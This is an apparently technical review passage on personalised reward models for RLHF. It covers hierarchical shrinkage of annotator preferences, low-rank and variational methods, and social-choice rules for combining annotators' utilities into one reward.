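Using one τ² for every feature still lets the model borrow information between prompts. If Δφ₁ and Δφ₂ are the feature differences for two pairs of responses, the covariance between an annotator's utility differences on those pairs is τ² · (Δφ₁ · Δφ₂). The model can therefore use an annotator's preference for brevity on one prompt to estimate their utilities on another, as it could with the brevity coefficient described earlier, provided that the language model represents brevity similarly across topics. But language models learn their features mainly by predicting text, so directions with large feature differences need not be the ones on which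 people disagree.

### Low-rank rewards, encoders and prototypes

Many personalised reward models assume that people differ along only a few directions. In the simplest version,

b_a = L z_a, with z_a ~ Normal(0, I)

where L has K columns shared by everyone and z_a is a list of K numbers for annotator a. The covariance matrix is then LLᵀ. With five directions and 4,096 features, L has 20,480 entries instead of Σ's 8.4 million. Each response gets a population score and five taste scores, and z_a determines how much each taste score counts for that annotator.

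*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a low-rank model without the normal distribution. A network gives each response B basis rewards, and each user has B non-negative weights that sum to one. Training fits the basis and the weights together by maximum likelihood. It averages the loss within each user before summing across users, so the busiest annotators don't dominate the shared basis as they do under complete pooling. Barreto and colleagues similarly learn a set of reward features from many people, then freeze them and fit only a new user's coefficients by ordinary logistic regression.

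Low-rank models can miss the preferences of small groups even before any shrinkage. Suppose 1% of annotators give some feature a weight 3 units higher than everyone else does. The variance of that weight across the population is 0.01 · 0.99 · 9 ≈ 0.09. A mild preference that varies smoothly across annotators with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25. A model with room for one more direction will tend to capture the mild preference, although the small group's preference is much stronger.

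A user embedding is a more flexible version of z_a. The model stores a list of numbers for each annotator and feeds it into a neural network together with the text, so its effect on the reward needn't be linear. A quadratic penalty on the embedding is again equivalent to a normal prior. However, the model has no stored embedding for a new annotator.

Variational preference learning avoids that problem with an encoder network, which takes an annotator's comparisons and outputs a normal distribution for z. A decoder network then turns z and a response into a reward. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train the two networks together in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. The training objective is higher when the model predicts the annotator's choices accurately, minus a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from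 a standard normal. The networks don't need retraining for a new annotator, because the encoder can process that person's comparisons directly.

Mixture and prototype models represent differences between annotators with a few reference points instead of a continuous distribution. In PAL, a 2024 method that Bose and colleagues review, each user has an ideal point in the feature space, and a response's reward depends on its distance from that point. The ideal point is a weighted average of shared prototypes. If all of a user's weight is on one prototype, PAL works like a latent-class model.

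Distributional preference learning, an earlier method that Poddar and colleagues use as a baseline, gives each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. This can show that a response is divisive, but not which annotators like it.

### A new annotator's first comparisons

The hierarchical model starts a new annotator at b_a = 0, which gives them the population reward. For example, the earlier coefficient on brevity has a mean of 0.2 and a between-annotator variance of 1. A new annotator compares responses that differ by one unit of brevity and eventually chooses the briefer one 80% of the time.

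| Comparisons so far | Briefer response chosen | Own estimate | Partially pooled estimate | Posterior standard deviation | Chance of choosing the briefer response next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | none | 0.20 | 1.00 | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 0.56 | 0.90 | 64% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 60% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 68% |
| 10 | 8 | 1.39 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 72% |
| 20 | 16 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 0.46 | 75% |
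| 40 | 32 | 1.39 | 1.23 | 0.35 | 77% |

The first choice moves the estimate by 0.36, and the last twenty together move it by only 0.11. A choice of the longer response in the first three pulls it back. (The last column uses the posterior mode and ignores the remaining uncertainty.)

If a team already has a pooled reward model, it's better to refit θ together with the annotator departures b_a than to freeze the pooled model as θ and fit only b_a. As explained earlier, pooling makes average utility differences too small.

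Methods without a common distribution handle the first comparisons differently. In the *LoRe* model, the likelihood of a single choice is highest when all of a new user's weight is on the basis reward that most favours the chosen response, so one comparison can assign the user entirely to that basis reward. With no comparisons, every set of weights fits equally well. A prior centred on the average weights would fix both problems and make the model hierarchical.

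In-context methods adapt to a new user by adding that user's comparisons to the input of a trained transformer, without changing any parameters. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) analyse a one-layer version in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. The model codes each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by the feature difference, and averages the results over the user's comparisons. It then multiplies this average by a fixed matrix to estimate the user's weights. Because of the averaging, a hundred identical comparisons move the prediction no further than one does, so the model doesn't become more confident as evidence accumulates.

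Sun and colleagues prove that this model's estimates can remain wrong for some users even with unlimited comparisons. For a feature difference of one unit and a coefficient b, the average approaches tanh(b/2), which levels off as b grows, and multiplying by a constant can't correct this. If the constant is set so that the estimate is correct for b = 1, a true coefficient of 4 is estimated as 2.1, and the predicted chance of choosing the preferred response is 89% instead of 98%.

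They conclude that adapting to unseen users from binary choices alone is fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformers, and propose adding response times, which contain information about the strength of a preference. The proof supports only the narrower conclusion that the linear decoding step introduces bias. In this example, a nonlinear step, 2 · artanh(0.964), recovers the coefficient of 4 from the binary choices. With many features, the weights can also be recovered as long as the features vary in every direction, because each set of weights then produces a different average. Response times may still help when comparisons are few.

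A larger transformer could even learn to shrink. The forecast with the lowest expected log loss averages the choice probability over the posterior, so training on many annotators with few comparisons each favours forecasts close to those of a hierarchical model. But such a network gives no direct estimate of the between-annotator variance, and its behaviour for unusual annotators depends on which annotators were in the training data.

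Well-chosen questions also help the model learn a new annotator's preferences faster. For example, a choice between two equally brief responses doesn't show whether the annotator prefers brevity. Poddar and colleagues use the encoder's uncertainty to pick the pairs expected to reveal the most about the annotator's latent variable z. In simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions.

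### Which of these are hierarchical models?

A hierarchical model, in the strict sense, gives each annotator parameters that persist across comparisons, treats those parameters as draws from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution's spread. Many personalised reward models do only the first of these.

| | What differs between annotators | Common distribution | Hierarchical in the strict sense? |
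|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised b_a | Feature weights | Normal | Yes, if τ² comes from the data |
| Poddar and colleagues | Code z from an encoder | Standard normal | Yes in form, with an approximate fit |
| Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Code z from an encoder | Standard normal, with very little weight | Only in form |
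| Bose and colleagues | Weights on basis rewards | None | No |
| Barreto and colleagues | Coefficients on learned features | None in the basic model | No |
| PAL | Weights on prototypes | None | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Comparisons in the input | None in the prediction rule | No |
| Liu, Lu and Sun | Reliability predicted from characteristics | None | No |
| Raj | Slope and offset of ratings | Normal, with estimated variances | Yes, but for ratings |

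In variational preference learning, the model can learn how much annotators differ even though the prior on z always has a variance of 1. The decoder can multiply z by any amount, so if annotators differ a lot, it learns to give z a large effect on the reward.

The weight on the penalty matters more. Kim and Kim average the log-likelihood over an annotator's comparisons, so with eight comparisons a standard normal prior corresponds to a penalty weight of 1/8. They test weights between 0.0000003 and 0.00003, at least 4,000 times smaller, which makes the penalty's pull towards the population negligible. The shared encoder may still learn to pull estimates somewhat towards the population, since it has to work for many annotators at once.

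The reliability model of Liu, Lu and Sun, covered earlier, has no parameter for the individual annotator. It assigns the same reliability to two annotators with the same age, education and other recorded characteristics, however differently they choose.

### Datasets that record who chose

All these methods need to know which comparisons came from the same person. PRISM and Community Alignment, both introduced earlier, record this.

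PRISM participants score the responses of several language models. Researchers convert these scores into pairwise comparisons, and the number of pairs depends on how they do it. Raj trained on 26,876 pairs, while Liu, Lu and Sun used 42,306. Such pairs don't quite satisfy the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that choices are independent. If someone scores three responses, the three resulting pairs can never form a cycle, whereas three separate choices sometimes do.

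Some pairs also reveal little about an annotator's taste. The survey by Liu and colleagues reproduces one in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. Most people would choose the second answer whatever they think of brevity or caution, so this comparison helps to estimate θ but provides little information about b_a.

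Community Alignment deals with this by making the candidate responses to a prompt less alike than independent samples would be, which Raj describes as negatively correlated sampling. A choice between a traditional response and a secular one is more informative about the annotator than a choice between two similar responses. Community Alignment's typical annotator also supplies more than three times as many comparisons as PRISM's. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), the dataset records fewer characteristics of each person than PRISM does, mainly demographics, education and political stance.

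Barreto and colleagues analyse whether a new dataset should have more raters or more comparisons from each. For a fixed model, they bound the gap between its average loss on the data and its loss in the population:

gap ≤ (1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm · (W/n + B))]

m is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each. W is the average variance of the loss within a rater, and B is the variance between raters of each rater's average loss. For a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound holds with probability 1 − δ, where g = ln(2/δ).

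Suppose W is 0.05, B is 0.02 and δ is 0.05. With 10,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.053 for 100 raters, 0.015 for 1,000 raters and 0.007 for 10,000 raters. Unlimited comparisons from the same 100 raters would leave the bound at 0.053, because B doesn't depend on n.

The bound is smallest with one comparison per rater. This is consistent with the earlier result that single comparisons can't reveal how annotators differ, because the bound describes how well the data measure a given model's average loss, and many raters are best for that. Barreto and colleagues treat the bound as a guide to trade-offs. Learning an individual's b_a takes several comparisons from that person, so a dataset for personalisation needs many raters with at least a handful of comparisons each.

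### Experiments with simulated users

The best-documented experiments on variational preference learning use simulated annotators. Poddar and colleagues created them from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses on several qualities. One type of user always prefers the more helpful response, and another the more honest one. A harder version adds users who judge by instruction-following or truthfulness. The model received two to eight of a user's comparisons before predicting others.

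Kim and Kim later repeated the comparison with newer language models and added their own method, swap-guided preference learning. The table gives the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly.

| | Pooled Bradley–Terry | Distributional | Variational | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, two types (GPT-2) | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 | – |
| Poddar and colleagues, four types (GPT-2) | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 | – |
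| Kim and Kim, two types (Llama-3.1-8B) | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| Kim and Kim, four types (Llama-3.1-8B) | 57.4 | 57.7 | 57.1 | 62.2 |

Poddar and colleagues measured the 25-point gain in the first row on data chosen to show it, after removing the pairs on which all user types agreed. With two types in equal numbers, a pooled model can do no better than guess on the remaining pairs. If the types disagreed on only a fifth of pairs, the same gain on those pairs would raise overall accuracy by five points. The pooled model's 62.6% accuracy in Kim and Kim's experiment suggests that their data contain many pairs on which the types agree.

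The variational method gave almost no improvement in Kim and Kim's runs. It often did not use z, a failure called posterior collapse. With four types, the encoder produced the same distribution for every user at all three penalty weights they tried. Every user then gets the population reward, as if τ² had been estimated as zero.

The penalty doesn't seem to be the main cause of collapse. If it were, the smallest weight should have been the least likely to cause collapse, but with two types it led to collapse in both language models and the middle weight didn't. Kim and Kim suggest that the decoder can predict most choices from the text alone, and that a few noisy comparisons are hard to compress into a useful z. Avoiding collapse also didn't guarantee much gain in accuracy. With two types and the middle weight, about 90% of the entries of z varied between users, but accuracy was only 0.1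 points above the pooled model's.

To keep the encoder from giving everyone the same code, they create an artificial opposite for each annotator by reversing all of that person's choices. Training encourages the encoder to give each pair codes with opposite means and the same uncertainty. This raised accuracy by five points with four annotator types and by one point with two.

In a hierarchical model, reversing all of an annotator's choices flips the sign of their estimated departure from the population mean without changing its size only if the average annotator is indifferent. In the earlier example with a population mean of 0.2, someone who chose A in 8 of 10 comparisons had a departure of 0.53 after shrinkage. If all ten choices are reversed, the same formula gives −0.71, because the reversed annotator is further from the mean. A flexible decoder may be able to account for this difference,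 but a rule that assumes the population is centred on indifference could distort estimates when most people lean the same way.

Simulated users are also easier to model than people because each belongs to one of two or four types and judges by a single quality on every prompt, so a few comparisons can identify the type. Real tastes seem to vary more smoothly, as in the five-country survey described earlier. Barreto and colleagues report that their method's advantage over a non-adaptive model grew with the number of raters and with how much the raters disagreed.

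A reward model that predicts choices better may not produce better personalised responses. Raj cites a study by Rezk and colleagues that found a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31 between a reward model's pair accuracy and the accuracy of the resulting chatbot.

### PEBS: shrinking each rater's use of the scale

Raj's PEBS, a 2026 workshop paper with one author, is the clearest application of classical shrinkage to a reward model. It works on ratings and leaves the reward model itself alone. For each rater it fits

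rating = slope · reward + offset + noise

The slope is how many points a rater adds for one more unit of reward, and the offset is the rater's baseline. PEBS fits both by least squares for each rater, then estimates how much the slopes and offsets vary between raters after subtracting the sampling variance. It then shrinks each rater's slope and offset towards the population mean, using the usual shrinkage weight.

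On PRISM, the offsets have a between-rater variance of 115.7, and the noise has a standard deviation of 23.5 points. If the reward scores are centred, the estimated offset for a rater with six ratings has a sampling variance of 23.5²/6 = 92 and a shrinkage weight of 0.56. The weight rises to 0.81 with 20 ratings and 0.97 with 144, the most anyone gave.

The typical error for 1,394 raters is 25.52 points with one shared slope and offset, 23.73 with separate fits and 23.33 with PEBS. PEBS therefore reduces the shared fit's error by 8.58%, with a 95% interval of 7.59% to 9.42%. The reduction is smaller in tests closer to real use. It is 7.55% when predicting each rater's later ratings from their earlier ones, and 5.88% when holding out whole conversations. On the held-out conversations, P-GenRM, a 2026 reward model that groups users around learned prototypes, achieved a larger reduction of 8.13%,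 but it needs extra computation for each prediction.

Most of the gain is irrelevant to comparisons because it comes from the annotators' offsets, which cancel out when an annotator compares two items. Shrinking only the offsets reduces the error by 7.46%, while shrinking only the slopes reduces it by 0.74%. The offset gain appears even when Raj scrambles the reward scores, because it mostly reflects which annotators give high ratings in general.

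That leaves the slope, which can't change which response wins, because multiplying both rewards by the same positive number and adding the same offset preserves their order. Raj states this as a formal proposition, and pair accuracy is 0.6834 with or without PEBS. (One rater has a slightly negative slope after shrinkage, but this doesn't alter the reported figure.) PEBS therefore can't represent two people who disagree about which response is better. Representing such disagreement requires a departure like b_a, which changes the weights on different features.

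The slope can still change how confident a prediction is, much as the reliability parameter does. The average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs falls by 5.7%, but the loss on the median pair hardly changes.

Raj also reports a gain in pair accuracy from a longer procedure, which relabels the comparisons using the corrected rewards and then trains a new model on them. On annotators absent from the new model's training data, accuracy rose by 8.8 points with Llama-3-8B and 12.9 with Mistral-7B. But by the proposition, the corrected rewards put each pair in the same order as the uncorrected ones. If the relabelling uses only that order, the shrinkage can't have produced the gain, and relabelling with the original reward model would have worked equally well.

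PEBS has higher error than the shared fit when each rater has given about three ratings, but lower error from five ratings onwards. Separate fits need 20 ratings per rater to match the shared fit. With the correct variances, partial pooling would never do worse than complete pooling on average, so PEBS probably uses the wrong weights for raters with so few ratings. Raj recommends using the shared fit until a rater has given five ratings. The threshold may be different for comparisons, because each one carries less information than a rating.

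Overall, PEBS does better than the shared fit for 71.9% of raters and worse for the other 28.1%. Raj warns that if people from underrepresented populations have given fewer ratings, shrinkage will pull their estimates furthest, and recommends checking minority raters separately when rare, extreme views matter. Demographics would be a poor substitute for individual estimates because they explain so little of how PRISM raters use the scale.

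The method also reduced error by 9.66% on PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated how harmful 150 prompts were, but by only 1.21% for authors in the OpenAssistant dataset. The gains on PRISM and PluriHarms held with three different reward models.

The gain reversed with some other language models, in an experiment without individual raters. HelpSteer2 has scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but doesn't identify who gave them, so Raj treated the five qualities as if they were five raters. After training on coherence, the error in predicting coherence fell by 42% with Phi-3-medium but rose by 171% with Llama-3-8B and 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. In both failures the reward scores were bunched together, which makes a slope hard to estimate. Five "raters" are also very few for estimating a between-rater variance. The reversals are a good reason to check the spread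 of the reward scores before using PEBS, but they aren't evidence that it fails with human raters.

The failure on MultiPref described earlier is more relevant to comparisons. Raj's formula predicted a 17.96% reduction in error, but the observed reduction was 0.47%. Raj suggests replacing the normal model with one better suited to answers in ordered categories, such as a beta-binomial model, but doesn't test one.

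## Turning many utilities into one reward

A hierarchical model produces a distribution of utilities, with a population mean, a spread and an estimate for each annotator or subgroup. A developer who trains one chatbot for everyone needs a single reward for each response. The model doesn't determine how to convert the distribution into that reward, so the developer has to choose a rule.

### Five rules and one disagreement

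Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B by 2 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer B by 4. Annotators in the larger group then choose A 88% of the time, and those in the smaller group choose B 98% of the time.

| Rule | Calculation | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | 0.6 · 2 − 0.4 · 4 = −0.4 | B |
| Population choice share | 0.6 · 88% + 0.4 · 2% = 54% for A | A |
| Majority | 60% prefer A | A |
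| Subgroup-weighted mean, if the smaller group is really 20% of the target population | 0.8 · 2 − 0.2 · 4 = +0.8 | A |
| Best outcome for the worst-off subgroup | A costs the smaller group 4, B costs the larger group 2 | B |

Mean utility gives strong preferences more influence. The choice share gives them little extra influence, because doubling a utility difference from 2 to 4 raises the chance of choosing the favourite by only 10 percentage points. Under the majority rule, strength has no effect. The subgroup-weighted mean uses poststratification, and here it favours A whenever the smaller group makes up less than a third of the target population.

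The worst-off rule needs a zero point, which comparisons can't supply. The table measures what each group loses by not getting its favourite. If we instead set everyone's utility for A to zero, choosing A leaves both groups at 0 and choosing B puts the larger group at −2, so the rule picks A.

The rules also differ in how they respond to estimation error. Suppose the smaller group's own data get a shrinkage weight of 0.6, while the larger group has so much data that its estimate hardly moves. The smaller group's estimate shrinks from −4 to −2.56, and the mean becomes 0.6 · 2 − 0.4 · 2.56 = +0.18, which favours A. Raw estimates are risky for the worst-off rule because it picks the lowest one. In the earlier example of 20 identical subgroups with eight annotators each, every subgroup's true mean was +0.5, but the lowest of the 20 raw means would be about −0.3 on average, so a developer using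 this rule would be protecting a subgroup from a harm that doesn't exist.

### Why pooled training follows Borda count

Developers who train a reward model on pooled comparisons have already chosen a rule for combining annotators' preferences, perhaps without realising it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when choices depend on something the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as who the annotator is, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, or average share of wins.

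Fitting the model adjusts each response's score until its average win rate under the model matches the one in the data. If response A has a higher score than response B, the model gives A a better chance than B against every opponent, so A's average win rate must be higher.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. Real reward models don't meet the last condition, because they compute scores from learned features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* shows that those features affect how the model aggregates disagreement. Richer features let the model distinguish more responses, but they can also expose cycles in the pooled preferences that no set of scores can fit.

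With two responses, the Borda count is the choice share, so a pooled reward model scores A higher in the 60/40 example. Adding a third response can change that ranking.

| Response | Utility, larger group | Utility, smaller group | Mean utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 59% |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1.6 | 69% |
| C | −3 | 2 | −1.0 | 22% |

B now ranks first, even though nobody's preference between A and B has changed and C is nobody's favourite. Including C helps B because both groups prefer B to C, while the smaller group prefers C to A. Whoever chooses which responses annotators see can therefore influence which one ranks first.

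Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and mean utility give the same ranking if people's departures from the mean are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response, apart from some unusual distributions. Otherwise the rankings can differ even if most choices in every pair favour the response with the higher mean utility, as in the earlier example with one divisive item.

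The two rules treat extreme preferences differently. When choices contain no noise, the Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile among all responses, so a strong preference for a response counts for little more than ranking it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Training on everyone's pooled choices would teach the chatbot to leave the grants out, even though they matter enormously to the students who need them. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

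They checked the theory on simulated data in which each alternative is a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, the utility is a. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin flip makes it either 2a or 0 with equal chance, so the mean utility is still a and is highest at a = 1. The Borda count, however, rises to 0.90 just below 0.8, drops to 0.45 at 0.8 and recovers only to 0.55 at a = 1. The scores from ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count.

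As a remedy, they propose using the distributional method mentioned earlier to optimise a low quantile of each response's scores, which works like a softer version of the worst-off rule. They tested this on the HH dataset, where half of the labels reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The best distributional model did so 32% of the time when ranking by the mean score and 13% when ranking by the 1% quantile, and it was about two percentage points less accurate than the standard model at judging helpfulness. The hidden factor was the labelling instructions rather than the annotators' tastes, and nobody trained a chatbot on the scores, so this is only indirect evidence about disagreement between people.

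Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe pooled training differently in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. If utilities are linear in known features and deployment prompts resemble training prompts, the pooled model gives each person the same average welfare as picking a random annotator for each question and following their choice. In the 60/40 example, it would answer A 54% of the time.

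This description assumes that the chatbot picks responses with the probabilities of the fitted Bradley–Terry model. Reward training favours the higher-reward response more strongly. It usually maximises the expected reward minus κ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. The optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/κ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. A's pooled lead is only 0.14, but if the two responses start out equally likely and κ is 0.1, the trained chatbot answers A 81% of the time. If κ is 0.02, it answers A over 99% of the time.

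The difference also affects whether annotators benefit from answering honestly. If the Borda winner is always chosen, someone who prefers A to B and B to C can help A by claiming to prefer C to B. If a random annotator decides each question, a false answer can only make that annotator's outcome worse. Under mean utility, annotators can gain by exaggerating, since a member of the smaller group who chose B every time, instead of 98% of the time, would seem to care more.

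### Max-min training and welfare floors

Max-min training applies the worst-off rule to a policy. With subgroup or latent-class rewards r_h, it looks for the policy π that maximises

min over subgroups h of the expected value of r_h(response) under π

usually with a KL penalty as well. One way to do this is to find the subgroup with the lowest expected reward, update the chatbot to raise that subgroup's reward, and repeat. Chakraborty and colleagues introduced the approach for language models in 2024 under the name MaxMin-RLHF.

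Since a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt, the solution is often a mixture. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare relative to a coin flip between the two responses. On that scale, always answering B gives the larger group −1 and the smaller group +2. In the 60/40 example, the max-min solution is the coin flip, because any other choice puts one group below zero.

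A less drastic rule is to maximise mean utility on the condition that nobody's welfare falls below a set floor. Max-min is the special case where the floor is as high as possible. If the floor is −0.5, the chatbot has to answer A at least a quarter of the time, which halves the average gain from 0.2 to 0.1. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor always amounts to giving extra weight to the people it protects. A floor of zero, for example, raises the larger group's weight from 0.6 to 0.8, which makes the two groups balance. The majority gets the extra weight here because maximising mean utility alone would push its welfare below the floor.

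Protecting everyone can require a much smaller sacrifice across many prompts. Suppose the two groups disagree on two prompts. Each group's preference has strength 4 on one prompt and 1 on the other, and the prompt that matters more is different for each group. Following the larger group on both prompts gives it a utility of 2.5 and the smaller group −2.5. If each group gets its way on the prompt it cares about more, both get 1.5.

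Wojtowicz and colleagues computed these policies for 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment, describing the responses with 15 features. Under mean utility, pooled training and the random-annotator rule, some people did worse than with coin flips. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. The loss came from a small number of people whose floors were binding. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted each person's preferences with no pooling. Since 15 coefficients are a lot to estimate from a typical 67 comparisons, I suspect that some of those people only looked extreme because of noise. Shrinking the estimates before setting floors would reduce this problem, but it would also pull the estimates for people who really are unusual toward the average.

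### How far pooled training can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a training method can lose. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

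They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same reliability parameter β. The largest possible difference in log-odds is then β. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited people. For the Borda rule, and so for pooled reward training with no limit on how far the chatbot can move, they prove that the distortion is at most the square of this expression.

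| β | Chance of choosing the favourite when the difference is largest | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for pooled reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 4.00 | 16.0 |

The best guarantee exceeds 1 because strong and weak preferences can cancel out. Suppose β is 4 and 17% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 83% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.1. Every response, including the special one, then wins almost exactly 50% of its comparisons. The special response has an average utility of 0.17, about twice the 0.083 of the others, but the win rates don't show which response it is.

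Pooled reward training can do much worse if the chatbot has to stay close to its starting point. Suppose β is 8 and nearly all comparisons are against a response Z that the starting chatbot almost never produces. Most people give X a utility of 0.125, Y a utility of 0 and Z a utility of 1, while 0.12% of people give Y a utility of 1 and X and Z a utility of 0. The majority almost always choose Z, so the few people who prefer Y give it a slightly better record against Z than X has. The reward model therefore scores Y above X, and the chatbot, which can't shift much probability to Z, moves towards Y even though X has about 100 times Y's average utility. In this setting the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β.

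These are worst cases, and real populations may be far from them. But they show that the choice of training method matters, because Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee even when the chatbot has to stay close to its starting point. Nash learning looks for a mixture of responses that wins at least half its comparisons against any other permitted mixture, instead of fitting scores.

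The lower bound for all methods depends on each person making only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues point out that enough repeated comparisons from one person would reveal that person's utilities, apart from a constant. A hierarchical model uses this information, so in principle it can find responses with a higher average utility than pooled win rates can. But the rule that then chooses a response has to use it too. However many comparisons each person makes, the bound still holds for any rule that gives little or no probability to a response that loses to every other one. In the 60/40 example, B loses to A but has the higher mean utility, so such a rule can't reliably pick the response with the highest mean.

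A chatbot that does well on average can still do badly for particular subgroups. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let the chatbot see which groups a user belongs to and give different groups different mixtures of responses. With one comparison per person, their algorithm eventually matches the best possible guarantee for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. If a group's members share a favourite response that the chatbot is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

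This can take a lot of data. With four responses and six groups, I calculate from the paper's formula that about 190,000 members of a group would each have to make a comparison before the theory guarantees, with 95% confidence, that no fixed mixture beats the policy by more than 55% to 45% in that group.

The method needed far less in practice. Brodkey and colleagues tested it on one simulated comparison per person, derived from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The distortion for the worst-off of six groups averaged 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population, and 1.12 with coffees served at random. Nash learning raised average welfare above random serving but lowered it for several groups. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the same data, which may make the advantage of grouping look larger than it would if they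 had chosen the groups without seeing any of the data.

### Are utilities comparable between people?

Mean utility, welfare floors and distortion all compare one person's utilities with another's. The main objection to them is that log-odds don't support such comparisons. A log-odds difference of 4 might mean that someone cares a lot, or only that they answer very consistently. If the smaller group's reliability parameter is 2 and the larger group's is 1, both groups have the same underlying difference of 2. The mean is then 0.6 · 2 − 0.4 · 2 = +0.4, and the rule picks A instead of B.

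Choices alone can't fully separate reliability from strength of preference. Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a common β and a common utility range from 0 to 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a 1955 theorem by Harsanyi to justify adding up utilities. The theorem derives a weighted sum from axioms about rational choice and a condition that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. But it doesn't supply the weights, and doubling someone's weight has the same effect as doubling their utilities.

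One reply is to normalise, for example by giving everyone's utilities the same range. With only A and B, each person's favourite gets 1 and the other response gets 0, so the mean becomes a majority vote and A wins. With C included, the mean is 0.60 for A and 0.76 for B, so B wins. Normalised utilities therefore depend on which responses are available. Normalising also gives someone who barely cares about any of the responses the same range as someone who cares a lot.

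Another reply is to use ordinal rules, such as majority voting on each pair, which depend only on which response each person prefers. These rules don't treat consistency as strength of feeling, but they can impose a large loss on a minority for a small gain to everyone else. In the data that Wojtowicz and colleagues examined, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences about kidney allocation and food donations but differed in their strength. They disagreed on direction in Community Alignment and in trolley problems. The choice between ordinal rules and mean utility matters most when people disagree on direction, so it matters for chatbots.

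Separate rewards avoid much of the problem. If the chatbot can give A to people who like A and B to people who like B, nobody has to decide whose preference is stronger. This works for the style of an answer but not for a kidney allocation policy, where one decision affects everyone. If the rewards are for subgroups rather than individuals, the strength of people's preferences must still be compared within each subgroup.

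I don't think the objection rules out mean utility, but anyone who uses it should check how much the result depends on the scale. In the 60/40 example, B wins only if the smaller group's preference is more than 1.5 times as strong as the larger group's. The ratio estimated from the log-odds is 2, so B still wins if that estimate is too high by less than a third. If the smaller group's annotators could plausibly be a third more consistent than the larger group's, the data aren't enough to determine whether B should win.

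### Carrying uncertainty into policy training

Suppose the posterior standard deviation of the mean difference is 0.2 for the larger group and 1.0 for the smaller group, because the smaller group has fewer annotators. The mean utility difference is still −0.4, but its standard deviation is √(0.6² · 0.2² + 0.4² · 1.0²) = 0.42, which leaves a 17% chance that A is better. A reward model that outputs only the posterior mean would give B the same lead if the standard deviation were 0.01.

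Posterior means are enough for a single choice by expected mean utility, but not for a rule that isn't an average. For instance, the lowest of several subgroups' posterior means isn't the expected welfare of the worst-off subgroup. To estimate that, the analyst can take a few thousand draws from the posterior, apply the rule to the utilities in each draw, and average the results. The draws also show how often each response wins, which can help a developer decide where to collect more comparisons.

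Uncertainty matters more during policy training, because training searches for responses with high estimated rewards, and some of those estimates are too high. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives this as a reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the chatbot from moving too far from its starting point and exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. But the penalty doesn't account for how much a response has been tested.

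Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious reward that does take uncertainty into account. They imagine an adversary who can replace the posterior distribution of the reward r with a worse one, at a cost proportional to how far it moves. The worst case is

cautious reward = −κ · ln E[exp(−r/κ)]

where the expectation is over the posterior and κ is, for simplicity, the same as in the KL penalty. If the posterior is normal with mean m and variance v, this equals m − v/(2κ). With a κ of 1, a response with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1 gets 0.70, and one with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 gets 0.98, so the second is now ahead. A very large κ gives back the posterior mean, and a κ near zero gives the lowest reward that the posterior allows.

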